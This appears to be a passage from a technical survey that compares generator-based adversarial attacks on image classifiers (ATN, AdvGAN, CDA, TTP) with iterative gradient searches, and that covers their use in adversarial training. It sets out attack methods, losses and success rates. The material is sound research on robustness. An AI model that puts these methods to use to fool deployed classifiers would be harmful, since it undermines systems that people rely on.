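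| Alternate 1 | 16.1% | 88.1% |
| Alternate 2 | 7.7% | 82.7% |
| Alternate 3 | 28.9% | 64.1% (unseen) |

Alternate 0 differed from the primary classifier only in its initial weights, yet it was no easier to fool than some classifiers with other architectures. This may be partly because the original digit remained a close second, so a small difference between two classifiers is enough to rank it first again.

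Training against three classifiers roughly doubled success on the two unseen ones. It is hard to say how much of that rise is due to the extra classifiers, partly because the two columns of results may compare different architectures. According to the paper, both columns come from the generator with a fully connected output layer, but the 82.5% in the first column and two related figures match the paper's earlier results for the upsampling generator.

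The other problem is that training may have added the three classification losses rather than averaging them. Closeness to the original would then have counted for only a third as much as before, and larger changes to the images could explain part of the gain. Success on the primary classifier fits this explanation. It rose from 61.8% to 89.9% at β = 0.010, although fooling three classifiers should be harder than fooling one. Baluja and Fischer did not report how much the images changed in either case.

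### Twenty generators for photographs

The second target was Inception ResNet v2, a Google classifier with 19.9% error on the ImageNet photo collection. Baluja and Fischer trained 20 generators, one for each combination of five designs and four target classes. Each generator trained for 6,400 steps with 20 images per step, about a tenth of one pass through the 1.2 million training images. The table shows the share of 1,000 altered validation images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

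| Generator | Parameters | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation network, built on the classifier's first layers | 3.4M | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Perturbation network, fully connected output | 233.7M | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Autoencoder, built on the classifier's first layers | 3.4M | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Autoencoder, resizing layers | 3.8M | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
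| Autoencoder, convolutions and deconvolutions | 12.8M | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

The autoencoders averaged 79% and the perturbation networks 51%. With the one architecture used in both designs, the autoencoder was ahead by 17 to 88 points, depending on the class.

The perturbation networks' failure on "volcano" is odd, because the researchers had chosen the learning rate, α and β from short trial runs on that class alone. The larger perturbation network succeeded on about 80% of images or more for each of the other three classes, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the failure. Training may have got stuck.

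### How architecture shaped the attacks

The autoencoders shrink an image and then enlarge it again, so they lose the exact position of edges. A sharp edge one pixel out of place has a higher L2 loss than a blurred one, so the networks learned to smooth boundaries. Those that enlarged the image with deconvolutions, a common type of upsampling layer, also left checkerboard patterns. The version with resizing layers had no checkerboards, but its images were even smoother.

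The autoencoders put many of their adversarial changes in regions with a lot of detail. In a photograph of a dog, several networks hardly touched the sky but altered the edges of the dog's face. According to Baluja and Fischer, the networks can't reproduce fine detail anyway, so they can place their changes where the reconstruction error is already high.

This is plausible, but the L2 loss doesn't penalize changes less in those places. If a reconstructed pixel in the dog's fur is wrong by +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, its average squared error is 0.04. Adding 0.1 to the pixel makes the error +0.3 or −0.1, which raises the average squared error by 0.01, to 0.05. The same change to a perfectly reconstructed sky pixel also adds 0.01. The focus on busy regions may therefore be due more to the classifier, which may respond more strongly to altered texture than to a slightly different sky.

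The largest generator had a quite different style. Its last layer connects 512 internal values to each of the 268,203 numbers in the output image, so it can store whole pictures at fixed positions. When the target was "soccer ball", it drew part of a ball in the lower left corner. Baluja and Fischer compare the result to DeepDream, a Google technique that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in an image. The smaller perturbation network placed its changes along the edges or in the corners. The researchers suggest that changes there were less likely to disturb the order of the other classes.

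The limit on the perturbation matters too. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) trained generators to produce one fixed pattern for all images. With a limit on the pattern's total size, the generator drew something like a bird in one corner. With a limit on each pixel, it spread the change over the whole image. The two examples also came from different architectures and attacked different classifiers, so the limit may not explain all of the difference.

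### Diversity across generators and within one

The evidence for "exceptional diversity" is a page of pictures. Baluja and Fischer drew most of them at random from the successful attacks, which is better than choosing them by hand, but they selected the enlarged details themselves. In one of the more striking pictures, darker and more irregular lines on the tarmac under a space shuttle change the label to "zebra". In another, a few orange dots on a dog's face are enough to change it to "volcano".

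The paper's pictures differ in photograph, target class, architecture and whether the network redraws the photograph or perturbs it. They come from many separately trained networks, so they can't show how much one network's output varies. The paper gives no measure of diversity. It says earlier attacks look alike, but it doesn't show per-input attacks on the same photographs for comparison.

The paper's results for single generators are mixed. Baluja and Fischer report that both kinds of perturbation network learned "to mostly ignore the input" and put nearly the same pattern on every image, though the pattern differed considerably between networks. The autoencoders changed each photograph differently, but this variation was not measured, and smoothed edges and checkerboards recurred throughout their output. All the generators were deterministic, so each produced only one output per image.

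A generator can do well in training by putting the same pattern on every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) had already shown that a single small perturbation can make a classifier mislabel most natural images. Poursaeed and colleagues found fixed patterns that changed each pixel by at most 10 of its 255 brightness levels and altered the predicted label of 80% to 84% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, depending on the classifier. A generator that finds such a pattern early in training can improve only a little by adapting the pattern to each image.

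*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, nevertheless repeated the claim of diversity and attributed the diversity to the expressiveness of neural networks. The ATN results don't fit that explanation well, because the generator with by far the most parameters was one of those that ignored the input. The abstract of the conference version of the ATN paper, *Learning to Attack* (2018), no longer mentions diversity.

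*NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) found the same uniformity in two more recent generators, LTP and BIA, which learn to change a surrogate classifier's internal representation of an image. The generators produced nearly identical patterns on every photograph. In the layer that LTP attacked, it strongly disturbed one of 512 channels and left about 83% almost unchanged. The channels that changed most all responded to the same kind of circular texture.

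To solve this, they trained a separate generator for each channel. They first trained all 512 generators for 15 minutes each, or 128 hours in total, then fully trained the best 40. On 16 convolutional classifiers, the first generator changed the label of 84.0% of images. At least one of the first ten generators succeeded on 93.9% of images, and at least one of the 40 succeeded on 96.2%. On seven transformers, a different type of network, the rates were 25.0%, 44.9% and 53.5%. Using more generators helped because different generators succeeded on different images.

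An attacker can therefore get more diverse attacks on a single input by training more generators. *Dual-Flow* (2025) groups trained generators with universal perturbations as "instance-agnostic" attacks, though it notes that generators are more flexible. That label fits some generators better than others, because some, like the ATN autoencoders, adapt to the image, while others apply essentially the same pattern to every image. An evaluator can tell the two kinds apart by measuring how much the perturbation varies from one image to the next.

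### The missing comparison with per-input search

Baluja and Fischer did not run a per-input attack on the same images, and they reported no figures for the size of their perturbations. Their results therefore can't show whether a generator's attacks are weaker than per-input optimization, or by how much. Poursaeed and colleagues noted that, without a fixed bound on their size, the perturbations might be large enough to detect.

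Even comparisons between two ATNs are uncertain, because the autoencoders succeeded more often than the perturbation networks but also changed more of each image. Success rates can be misleading when nothing limits how much an image changes. In one digit experiment, Baluja and Fischer applied the ten digit generators one after another, each to the previous one's output. All ten succeeded on 741 of 1,000 images, compared with 283 when each generator started from the original, but most of the digits were unrecognizable by the ninth step.

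Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, ran the comparison under a common limit. They adapted the ATN for an adversarial attack competition, in which they came second. They dropped the similarity penalty, changed the classification loss, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 16 of 255 levels. Any change of label counted as a success, which is easier than causing a chosen label.

| Attack | Labels changed on the classifier it was prepared against |
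|---|---|
| One gradient step | 71% |
| PGD | 99% |
| Ten gradient steps with momentum | 99% |
| Generator, loss on internal features | 91% |
| Generator, loss on the top two classes | 97% to 98% |

The best generator was one or two points behind search, but both succeeded on almost every image, so this test could hardly reveal a larger gap. At perturbation limits of 2, 4 and 6 levels, the momentum attack still succeeded on most images and the generator did poorly. Dong and colleagues had trained a generator specifically for a limit of 4, so its poor result there can't come only from clipping a larger perturbation. The generator did better than the momentum attack at limits above 8 on classifiers that neither attack had used in preparation.

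Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022), in *ReFace*, studied the gap on face recognition. They compared 30 steps of PGD with a U-Net, an encoder and decoder with direct connections that carry fine detail from one to the other, under the same pixel limits. The U-Net was much weaker than PGD even on its own training images, so poor generalization did not explain the gap. Adding more layers of the same kind helped only a little. A new design that did more of its processing at each resolution nearly closed the gap on the model under attack. It also beat a single fixed pattern at equal distortion, which suggests that using the input helps when the architecture is suited to it.

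The speed claim is easier to accept, although Baluja and Fischer gave no timings. They reasoned that an ATN is faster than even a single gradient step, as long as it is not much larger than its target. On a graphics processor, Hussain and colleagues measured 3.73 seconds per image for PGD and 2.8 milliseconds for an ATN, a speedup of about 1,300 times. The same table implies a speedup of about 6,400 times on an ordinary processor, although they claim a speedup of more than 10,000 times.

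Baluja and Fischer said that training an ATN against Inception ResNet v2 took hours, and proposed using such generators to supply a classifier with varied attacks during its own training. At the speeds measured on face recognition, the time saved on about 970 images would offset each hour of training on the same hardware.

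## AdvGAN and its successors against iterative gradient attacks

Baluja and Fischer's work left open whether generators or per-input attacks are stronger. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) compared the two in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* and reported that their generator, AdvGAN, beat the per-input attacks. Later papers claimed that generators' attacks also transfer better. Both claims depend heavily on how long the per-input searches ran.

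### How AdvGAN trains

AdvGAN builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. AdvGAN's generator G reads an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The altered image x + G(x) then goes to the discriminator D and to the frozen target f, and the trainer minimizes

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

over G's weights, where α and β set how much the last two parts count.

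L_adv pulls the classifier towards a class t the attacker has chosen. Xiao and colleagues used the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t, set to zero once t leads. Unlike the ATN loss, this one doesn't penalize very high confidence in t, but it doesn't reward widening the lead either.

L_GAN is the usual GAN objective:

average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

The discriminator is trained to raise this number by giving real images values near 1 and altered images values near 0. The generator is trained to lower it by making altered images that the discriminator scores as real. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.

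L_hinge is the distortion penalty, the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), where ‖G(x)‖ is the perturbation's total size and c is a limit set by the attacker. With c = 2, a perturbation of size 1.5 incurs no penalty and one of size 2.5 incurs a penalty of 0.5. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *GAP++* that such a penalty can't guarantee that the generator respects the limit on new images. The penalty also applies to total size, whereas the experiments capped the change to each pixel at 0.3 on MNIST's 0-to-1 scale, so a separate step must have imposed the cap.

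Xiao and colleagues tested what each part of AdvGAN contributes on MNIST. With the attack loss and a plain size penalty, as in the ATN, the generator succeeded on 86.2% of digits. The hinge raised this to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%. The last gain is surprising, because adding a realism term can't lower the best attack loss the generator can reach. The discriminator may have made training easier or kept the generator from overfitting. It may also have kept perturbations small, so the cap on each pixel removed less of them.

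As with an ATN, the attacker needs the target's gradients only during training, a setting that Xiao and colleagues call semi-whitebox. Excluding training time, AdvGAN's generator produced 1,000 altered images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for a single gradient step and more than three hours for Carlini and Wagner's optimization attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

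AdvGAN's attacks on the classifier Inception-v3 succeeded on all 100 test photographs, with each pixel changed by at most 0.01. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of original and altered photographs and asked which looked more realistic. Across 500 choices, the workers picked the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

### Copying a target through its answers

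An attacker who sees only the target's outputs can train a copy of it, a process called distillation, and attack the copy. In the simplest version, which Xiao and colleagues call static, the attacker trains the copy to match the target's outputs on ordinary images, then trains the generator against the copy.

The static copy matches the target on ordinary images but may not match it on the images the generator alters, so the generator can succeed by exploiting errors that only the copy makes. The dynamic version therefore alternates between improving the generator against the current copy and retraining the copy on the target's outputs for the newly altered images.

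| Target | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST classifier B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST classifier C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The copy had the same architecture as classifier C, which probably explains why the static version did so well against C. On the other targets, most of the success comes from retraining the copy on the generator's output. Training the attacker uses the target's answers, but the finished generator makes no queries on a new image.

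### Hardened classifiers and the MNIST challenge

Xiao and colleagues next tested AdvGAN on classifiers defended by adversarial training, or training on adversarial images. They applied three versions of this defence to each of five architectures. The table shows their results for the version that trains on PGD attacks, with changes to each pixel limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

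| Hardened classifier | One gradient step | Carlini and Wagner's attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

AdvGAN had the highest attack success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of classifier and defence. The exception was on classifier B, although the paper describes AdvGAN as ahead throughout. The rates are low because the attackers didn't know about the defence. They prepared every attack on the undefended classifier and then tried it on the defended one. The experiment therefore measures how well attacks transfer between two versions of a model, and the baselines transfer poorly. One takes a single gradient step, which is a crude search. The other looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the first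 model, which leaves little margin for fooling a second. The comparison doesn't include PGD.

Mądry's group ran a public challenge that tests attack strength more directly. It published the weights of an MNIST classifier adversarially trained with PGD and invited attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.3. Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN against the published classifier itself.

| Attack, with access to the classifier's weights | Accuracy left |
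|---|---|
| One gradient step | 95.2% |
| PGD | 93.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 91.7% |
| AdvGAN | 88.9% |

The classifier misread 11.1% of digits under AdvGAN's attack and 6.3% under PGD's. AdvGAN also ranked first among the black-box entries reported at the time, reducing accuracy to 92.8%, so it caused more errors without access to the weights than PGD did with access.

Here the generator clearly beat per-input search on the same model under the same pixel limit. But this can't show that the generator produced attacks that search couldn't find, because PGD's result depends on its number of steps and restarts, which the paper's table doesn't report. A search that started from AdvGAN's output and kept the best image it found would do at least as well as AdvGAN on every digit.

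### Why a generator's attacks might transfer better

A search on one image can exploit any quirk of the surrogate, including quirks that no other model has. A generator has to perturb thousands of images with one set of weights, so it gains little from quirks that appear on only one image. This is a stronger reason to expect its attacks to work on new images than on new models, because every training image passes through the same surrogate, and the generator can learn quirks that this surrogate has on all images.

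The early generator papers provide little support for either form of the argument. Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer only for single patterns applied to every photograph, and they ran no per-input attack for comparison. A pattern trained against the classifier VGG-16 changed the label of 89.6% of images on the closely related VGG-19 and 52.2% on ResNet-152. Training against both VGG models raised the ResNet-152 figure only to 54.1%. A pattern trained against ResNet-152 changed 31.9% of labels on VGG-16.

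GAP's generators, which read the image, were not always better than fixed patterns, even on the model under attack. With changes of at most 10 levels, GAP altered 80.8% of VGG-16's labels, compared with 83.7% for one fixed pattern. A network that reads the image could ignore it and output that pattern, so the shortfall on VGG-16 must come from training. On Inception-v3, GAP reached 98.3% and the fixed pattern 82.7%.

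Mao and colleagues list poor transfer as one of two practical faults of generator attacks, and acknowledge in their conclusion that their own generator, GAP++, shares it. GAP++ addresses the other fault, the need to train a network for each target class, by taking the desired class as a second input. They compared it with GAP and a single gradient step but left out iterative attacks, arguing that they are slow and need many passes through the target model. On average, GAP++ left classifiers with accuracy 2 to 3 points lower than GAP did, but this doesn't show how it compares with iterative attacks.

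The evidence for better transfer therefore comes from two papers by one research group. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a generator method that later papers call CDA. Its training loss uses the difference between the classifier's scores for the altered and original images, rather than the scores for the altered image alone, so the generator has to move the classifier away from its original prediction. With a generator trained against ResNet-152, this loss raised the share of changed labels from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

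The researchers prepared CDA and six iterative or one-step attacks on a surrogate, Inception-v3, and tested them on 1,000 photographs. Each attack could change a pixel value by up to 16 levels, and any change of label counted as a success. TI-DIM, the strongest iterative attack, randomly resizes the image at each step and smooths the gradient to avoid overfitting to the surrogate. It succeeded on 59% to 75% of images on three unseen classifiers, while a CDA generator trained on paintings succeeded on about 99%. On three adversarially trained classifiers, TI-DIM succeeded on 37% to 47% of images and CDA on 65% to 75%, which rose to 76% to 85% when the researchers smoothed CDA's output.

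The generator was trained only on paintings, not photographs, which is the best evidence that some weaknesses are common to many images and models. In a more extreme test, the researchers trained a generator on comics against a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, then used it to attack ordinary photo classifiers. With pixel changes of up to 16 levels, it changed 67.8% of VGG-19's labels and 51.8% of ResNet-50's. Random noise of the same size changed 33.8% and 25.8%, so part of any such rate doesn't depend on how well the attack is designed.

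CDA beats TI-DIM by a wide margin, averaging 32 percentage points on ordinary classifiers and 38 on hardened ones. The paper reports "absolute" gains of 46.6% and 86.5%, but these are relative. Longer training improved transfer to ordinary classifiers but harmed transfer to hardened classifiers, so the researchers stopped training early for the hardened ones. They studied training length and smoothing on the same 1,000 photographs, with one of the hardened test classifiers, which favours CDA. Three sets of results for hardened classifiers appear twice in the comparison, under different attacks or surrogates, which suggests copying errors.

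### Steering unseen models to a chosen class

Making an unseen model choose one particular wrong class is much harder than making it choose any wrong class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) argues that iterative attacks fail at this because they follow the surrogate's boundaries between classes, which differ from model to model. The paper's generator, TTP, is trained to make altered images resemble the target class as a whole.

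For each target class, training uses 1,300 images of that class and 50,000 other source images to alter. The surrogate extracts features from both sets. The main loss measures how much the feature distributions of the altered and target images differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. A second copy of this loss uses rotated, cropped or recoloured versions of the source images, to make the pattern robust to such changes. A third term compares how similar images in a batch are to one another. None of the terms use class labels, and the method also works with a surrogate trained without them.

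The table shows how often a model chose the target class when ResNet-50 was the surrogate. Each rate is an average over ten target classes and about 50,000 photographs, with one altered image per case and pixel changes of up to 16 levels. The first three attacks are per-input searches and the rest are generators. DIM is the resizing half of TI-DIM, and Po-TRIP uses a loss designed for targeted attacks.

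| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 93.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| DIM | 99.0% | 15.5% | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Po-TRIP | 99.2% | 19.4% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GAP | 96.8% | 71.7% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| CDA | 96.3% | 73.6% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| TTP | 97.0% | 81.6% | 78.2% | 80.6% |

The two better searches are 2 or 3 points ahead of the generators on the surrogate but about 40 to 70 points behind on every other model. GAP also transfers well, although it trains on class scores, which the researchers theorize causes poor transfer. The distribution-matching loss increases the generators' lead on the other models, but most of that lead exists without it.

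The same TTP generators rarely succeeded against adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, even when the training used changes of only half a level (4.6% of images) or one level (0.6%). If TTP exploits features that ordinary models share, adversarially trained models apparently don't respond to them in the same way.

### More steps and a simpler loss

Naseer and colleagues ran the competing attacks with their default settings. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed how much those defaults matter. Researchers had typically stopped targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer because untargeted attacks, which aim for any error, converge that quickly, but targeted attacks take longer.

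Zhao and colleagues combined momentum with random resizing and gradient smoothing, and changed the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, has the derivative

∂L/∂z = p − 1

where z is the surrogate's raw score (logit) for the target class and p its probability for that class. When p reaches 0.99, the derivative has shrunk to −0.01. The logit loss is simply −z, whose derivative is always −1, so the search keeps pushing after the surrogate is convinced.

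| Attack from ResNet-50 | Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit loss | 20 | 29.3% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Logit loss | 300 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |

Vanishing gradients are probably not the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues' search divides each gradient by its size before adding it to the momentum, then keeps only the signs, so shrinking every entry by the same factor would change nothing unless the numbers became too small for the computer to represent. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. Cross-entropy also pushes down the classes that still compete with the target, while the logit loss only raises the target. Other models may not have the same competing classes as the surrogate.

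Stopping attacks early can also rank them in the wrong order. In a test with several surrogates, Po-TRIP's loss had a higher success rate than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but a lower one after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%). The ranking also depends on the target class. Cross-entropy had a higher success rate than the logit loss when the target was the classifier's second guess for the original image (89.9% against 83.8%), but a lower one when the target was the least likely of 1,000 classes (25.1% against 52.8%).

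Zhao and colleagues then compared the logit attack with TTP, using 300 steps and the same ten target classes.

| Largest change per pixel | Surrogates | Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | ResNet-50 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| 16 levels | ResNet-50 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% |
| 16 levels | four ResNets | TTP | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 levels | four ResNets | Logit | 99.4% | 97.7% |
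| 8 levels | ResNet-50 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% |
| 8 levels | ResNet-50 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% |
| 8 levels | four ResNets | TTP | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 levels | four ResNets | Logit | 92.6% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate and the larger budget, the generator leads by 4 to 6 points, compared with about 60 in the 2021 comparison. Search matches or beats the generator in the other three settings, and leads by more than 20 points with four surrogates and the smaller budget. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP relies on drawing recognizable parts of the target class, which requires larger pixel changes than 8 levels allow. Dong and colleagues' competition generator also beat search only at larger budgets.

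Zhao and colleagues don't say, in describing the comparison, whether they retrained TTP for the 8-level limit. If its generators were trained for 16 levels, part of TTP's weakness at 8 may also come from that mismatch, which hurt SPARK badly too.

Search on a single image can also find patterns that work across many images on some models, but training on many images seems to find much better ones on others. Zhao and colleagues ran the logit attack on a plain grey image, then added the resulting perturbation to 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16 this produced the intended class 65.9% of the time, averaged over 1,000 target classes, without any training data. On Inception-v3 the rate was only 4.7%, at a perturbation limit of 16 levels. Poursaeed and colleagues' trained patterns had reached 52.0% on Inception-v3 at a limit of 10, averaged over ten classes.

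### Whether the comparisons are fair

The comparisons use the same surrogate model and the same per-pixel limit for both attacks, apart from the doubt about TTP at 8 levels. The total change can still differ, since one attack may change every pixel by the full limit and another only some of them. None of the comparisons matches data or compute. TTP trains on tens of thousands of images that the iterative search doesn't use, while the search does hundreds of times more computation on each new image.

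Compute can be estimated from the published settings. TTP trains for 20 passes over 50,000 images, each in an original and an augmented version, so about 2 million altered images go through the surrogate for each target class. A 300-step search sends one image through it 300 times. The generator therefore needs less compute than search only after roughly 6,700 images per target class, or more if the generator's own computation is included. Zhao and colleagues attacked about 1,000 images per class, so TTP used more compute than search in their test. The 2021 comparison used 49,950 per class. For that many images, a 300-step search would have used over seven times as much compute as training TTP, and a 20-step search about half as much.

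For an attacker with few images to attack, a long iterative search needs less compute than training a generator, requires no extra data, and transfers about as well or better. For an attacker with tens of thousands of images and a fixed list of target classes, TTP gives comparable transfer from one surrogate at 16 levels, with a fraction of the compute.

Zhao and colleagues' correction applies to targeted attacks. They found that untargeted attacks converge after few steps, so extra steps would probably not have closed TI-DIM's 25- to 40-point deficit against CDA, though a better loss or better augmentation might have.

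### Evaluations since 2022

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduced an iterative attack that optimizes each perturbation on the whole image and part of it at once, rewarding similar features in both. This gives an attack optimized on one image some of the generality that a generator gets from training on many. The method improved results only slightly when the attack already used the logit loss.

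*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adds a fine-tuning stage after the search and averages over the fine-tuning steps. With cross-entropy loss, this raised the targeted transfer rate from 11.3% to 50.3% for examples crafted on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-16. The logit attack gained about 10% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and its success on Inception-v3 nearly doubled. TTP's 2021 results therefore no longer beat the best available search, and Zhao and colleagues' comparison may understate how well search now performs.

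Generators have also developed, mostly in a different direction, and according to Nakka and Alahi, most of the recent ones attack the surrogate's internal representation of the image, as LTP and BIA do. They argue that iterative attacks transfer poorly when the target's architecture differs a lot from the surrogate's. Generators have the same problem, and Nakka and Alahi's own first generator performed much worse on transformers.

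Attacks have used diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, mainly to aid per-input search. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimizes each adversarial image through the compressed internal space of a generative image model, using the gradients of a surrogate classifier. The generative model supplies realistic images but has not been trained to attack, so the method still has to run a search for every input. The paper prepares attacks on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16, and evaluates 1,000 images on unseen models and five defences. Its seven baselines include the diffusion-based DiffAttack and several gradient-based searches, but no one-pass generator such as CDA or TTP, so beating them would not show whether an attacker should train a generator.

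*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six classes, including generators, and proposes a standard framework for evaluating them. Generators and searches can't be ranked reliably in general until results under common conditions cover long searches and retrained generators at several budgets. For targeted attacks, the large lead that generators held in 2021 came mostly from comparing them with short searches. For untargeted attacks, CDA's lead over the searches of 2019 still stands, though the reservations about how its developers tuned it also apply. On vision-language models, SPARK on its own transferred less well than a 300-step search with the same surrogates.

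## Attack generators used to train more robust classifiers

Adversarial training, like success rates on a fixed classifier, can measure a generator's strength. If a classifier trains on a generator's attacks until it withstands them, but PGD then breaks it with perturbations of the same size, the generator must have missed some attacks. In 2017, Baluja and Fischer proposed training classifiers on generated attacks because a network produces them much faster than a search does. Developers now harden language models in a similar way, against trained attackers such as GPT-Red.

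### The min-max objective and its cost

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem inside another:

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ] over θ

The inner maximization searches for the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer minimization adjusts the classifier's weights θ so that it labels the perturbed images correctly.

The inner part takes most of the compute. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, so ten steps plus the weight update take about eleven times as much compute as ordinary training. The trainer can't reuse stored attacks, because every update of θ changes which perturbations work. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports that, for a large CIFAR-10 classifier, one pass through the training images took 107 seconds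 without attacks and 1,311 seconds with ten-step PGD.

A generator would replace the inner search with a single network:

minimize over θ, maximize over φ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + G(xᵢ; φ), yᵢ)

By the earlier inequality, this training loss never exceeds the true objective for any θ. The classifier can therefore reduce it either by removing its weaknesses or by changing so that the generator's attacks fail while others still succeed. Testing with PGD can expose the second outcome, but a classifier that withstands PGD may still be vulnerable, because PGD can also miss attacks. *Machine vs Machine* (2017), which trained a classifier against an attack network, concluded from its error rates that learned attacks and gradient attacks are fundamentally different.

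The test assumes that training on stronger attacks produces more robust classifiers, and there is some evidence for this. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* strengthened PGD by choosing the size of each step adaptively. Under this stronger attack, an MNIST classifier was 86.1% accurate when trained with ordinary PGD and 88.0% accurate when trained with the stronger version.

### Generators that see only the image

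The simplest version of Baluja and Fischer's proposal would train a generator once, against a finished classifier, and use its attacks to train a new classifier, but those attacks would soon be out of date. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, tested a similar defence, using stored attacks made by gradient steps on an undefended classifier instead of by a generator. Under ten-step PGD, the resulting classifiers' accuracy was 11.4% on CIFAR-10, 2.7% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0% on MNIST.

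Wang and Yu's own method trains the generator and the classifier together. The generator takes the image as input but not the classifier's weights or gradients, and its last layer keeps every perturbation within the budget. The classifier tended to overpower the generator, so the generator took five gradient steps on each batch for every classifier step, and 25 on MNIST. The table shows accuracy against attackers with full access to the classifier.

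| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Trained against | No attack | One gradient step | PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 98.7% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Generator | 99.3% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| SVHN, 0.05 | Generator | 96.3% | 91.5% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | PGD | 75.3% | 47.6% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | Generator | 91.1% | 72.8% | 44.3% |

On MNIST, the generator did not produce some attacks that, if used in training, would have made the classifier about six points more accurate under PGD. On SVHN, the classifier resists a single gradient step well, but ten steps cut its accuracy by more than half. According to the paper, PGD training gave better accuracy under PGD on SVHN.

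The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. Generator training is three points ahead of PGD training in the figures, but the PGD-trained classifier is more robust under PGD according to the text, so either the figures or the text must be wrong. Even if the figures are right, the generator-trained classifier's accuracy falls by 28 points when the attack goes from one step to ten, compared with 6 points for the PGD-trained classifier. This suggests that the generator's attacks were closer to a single gradient step than to a full search.

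Wang and Yu also varied what the generator could see, and found that seeing the image helped it against a fixed classifier but not against one that was still training. Against a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, a large generator that read the image reduced accuracy to 6.1%, compared with 1.3% for PGD. A generator that received only the class label, and so could produce only ten patterns, reduced it to 11.2%. They then trained new classifiers together with each kind of generator. Under PGD, the two classifiers trained with image-reading generators kept 33.4% and 33.6% accuracy, and the one trained with the label-only generator kept 37.7%.

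All of these scores are below the 44.3% in the main experiment. Wang and Yu concluded that training choices, such as step size and how many steps each network takes, matter more than the generator's architecture.

### Giving the attacker the target's gradient

Jiang and colleagues compared three attackers, each trained together with a classifier. The first, which they call naive, sees only the image. The second also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss on that image. The third uses the gradient in two successive steps. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel, about 8 of 255 levels. For each method, the paper reports the worst of five runs.

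| Attacker used in training | Seconds per pass through the data | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 294 | 94.5% | 0.01% | not reported |
| Image and gradient | 618 | 85.8% | 51.2% | 47.7% |
| Image and gradient, two steps | 805 | 85.4% | 54.3% | 52.1% |
| PGD, ten steps | 1,311 | 87.3% | 47.0% | not reported |

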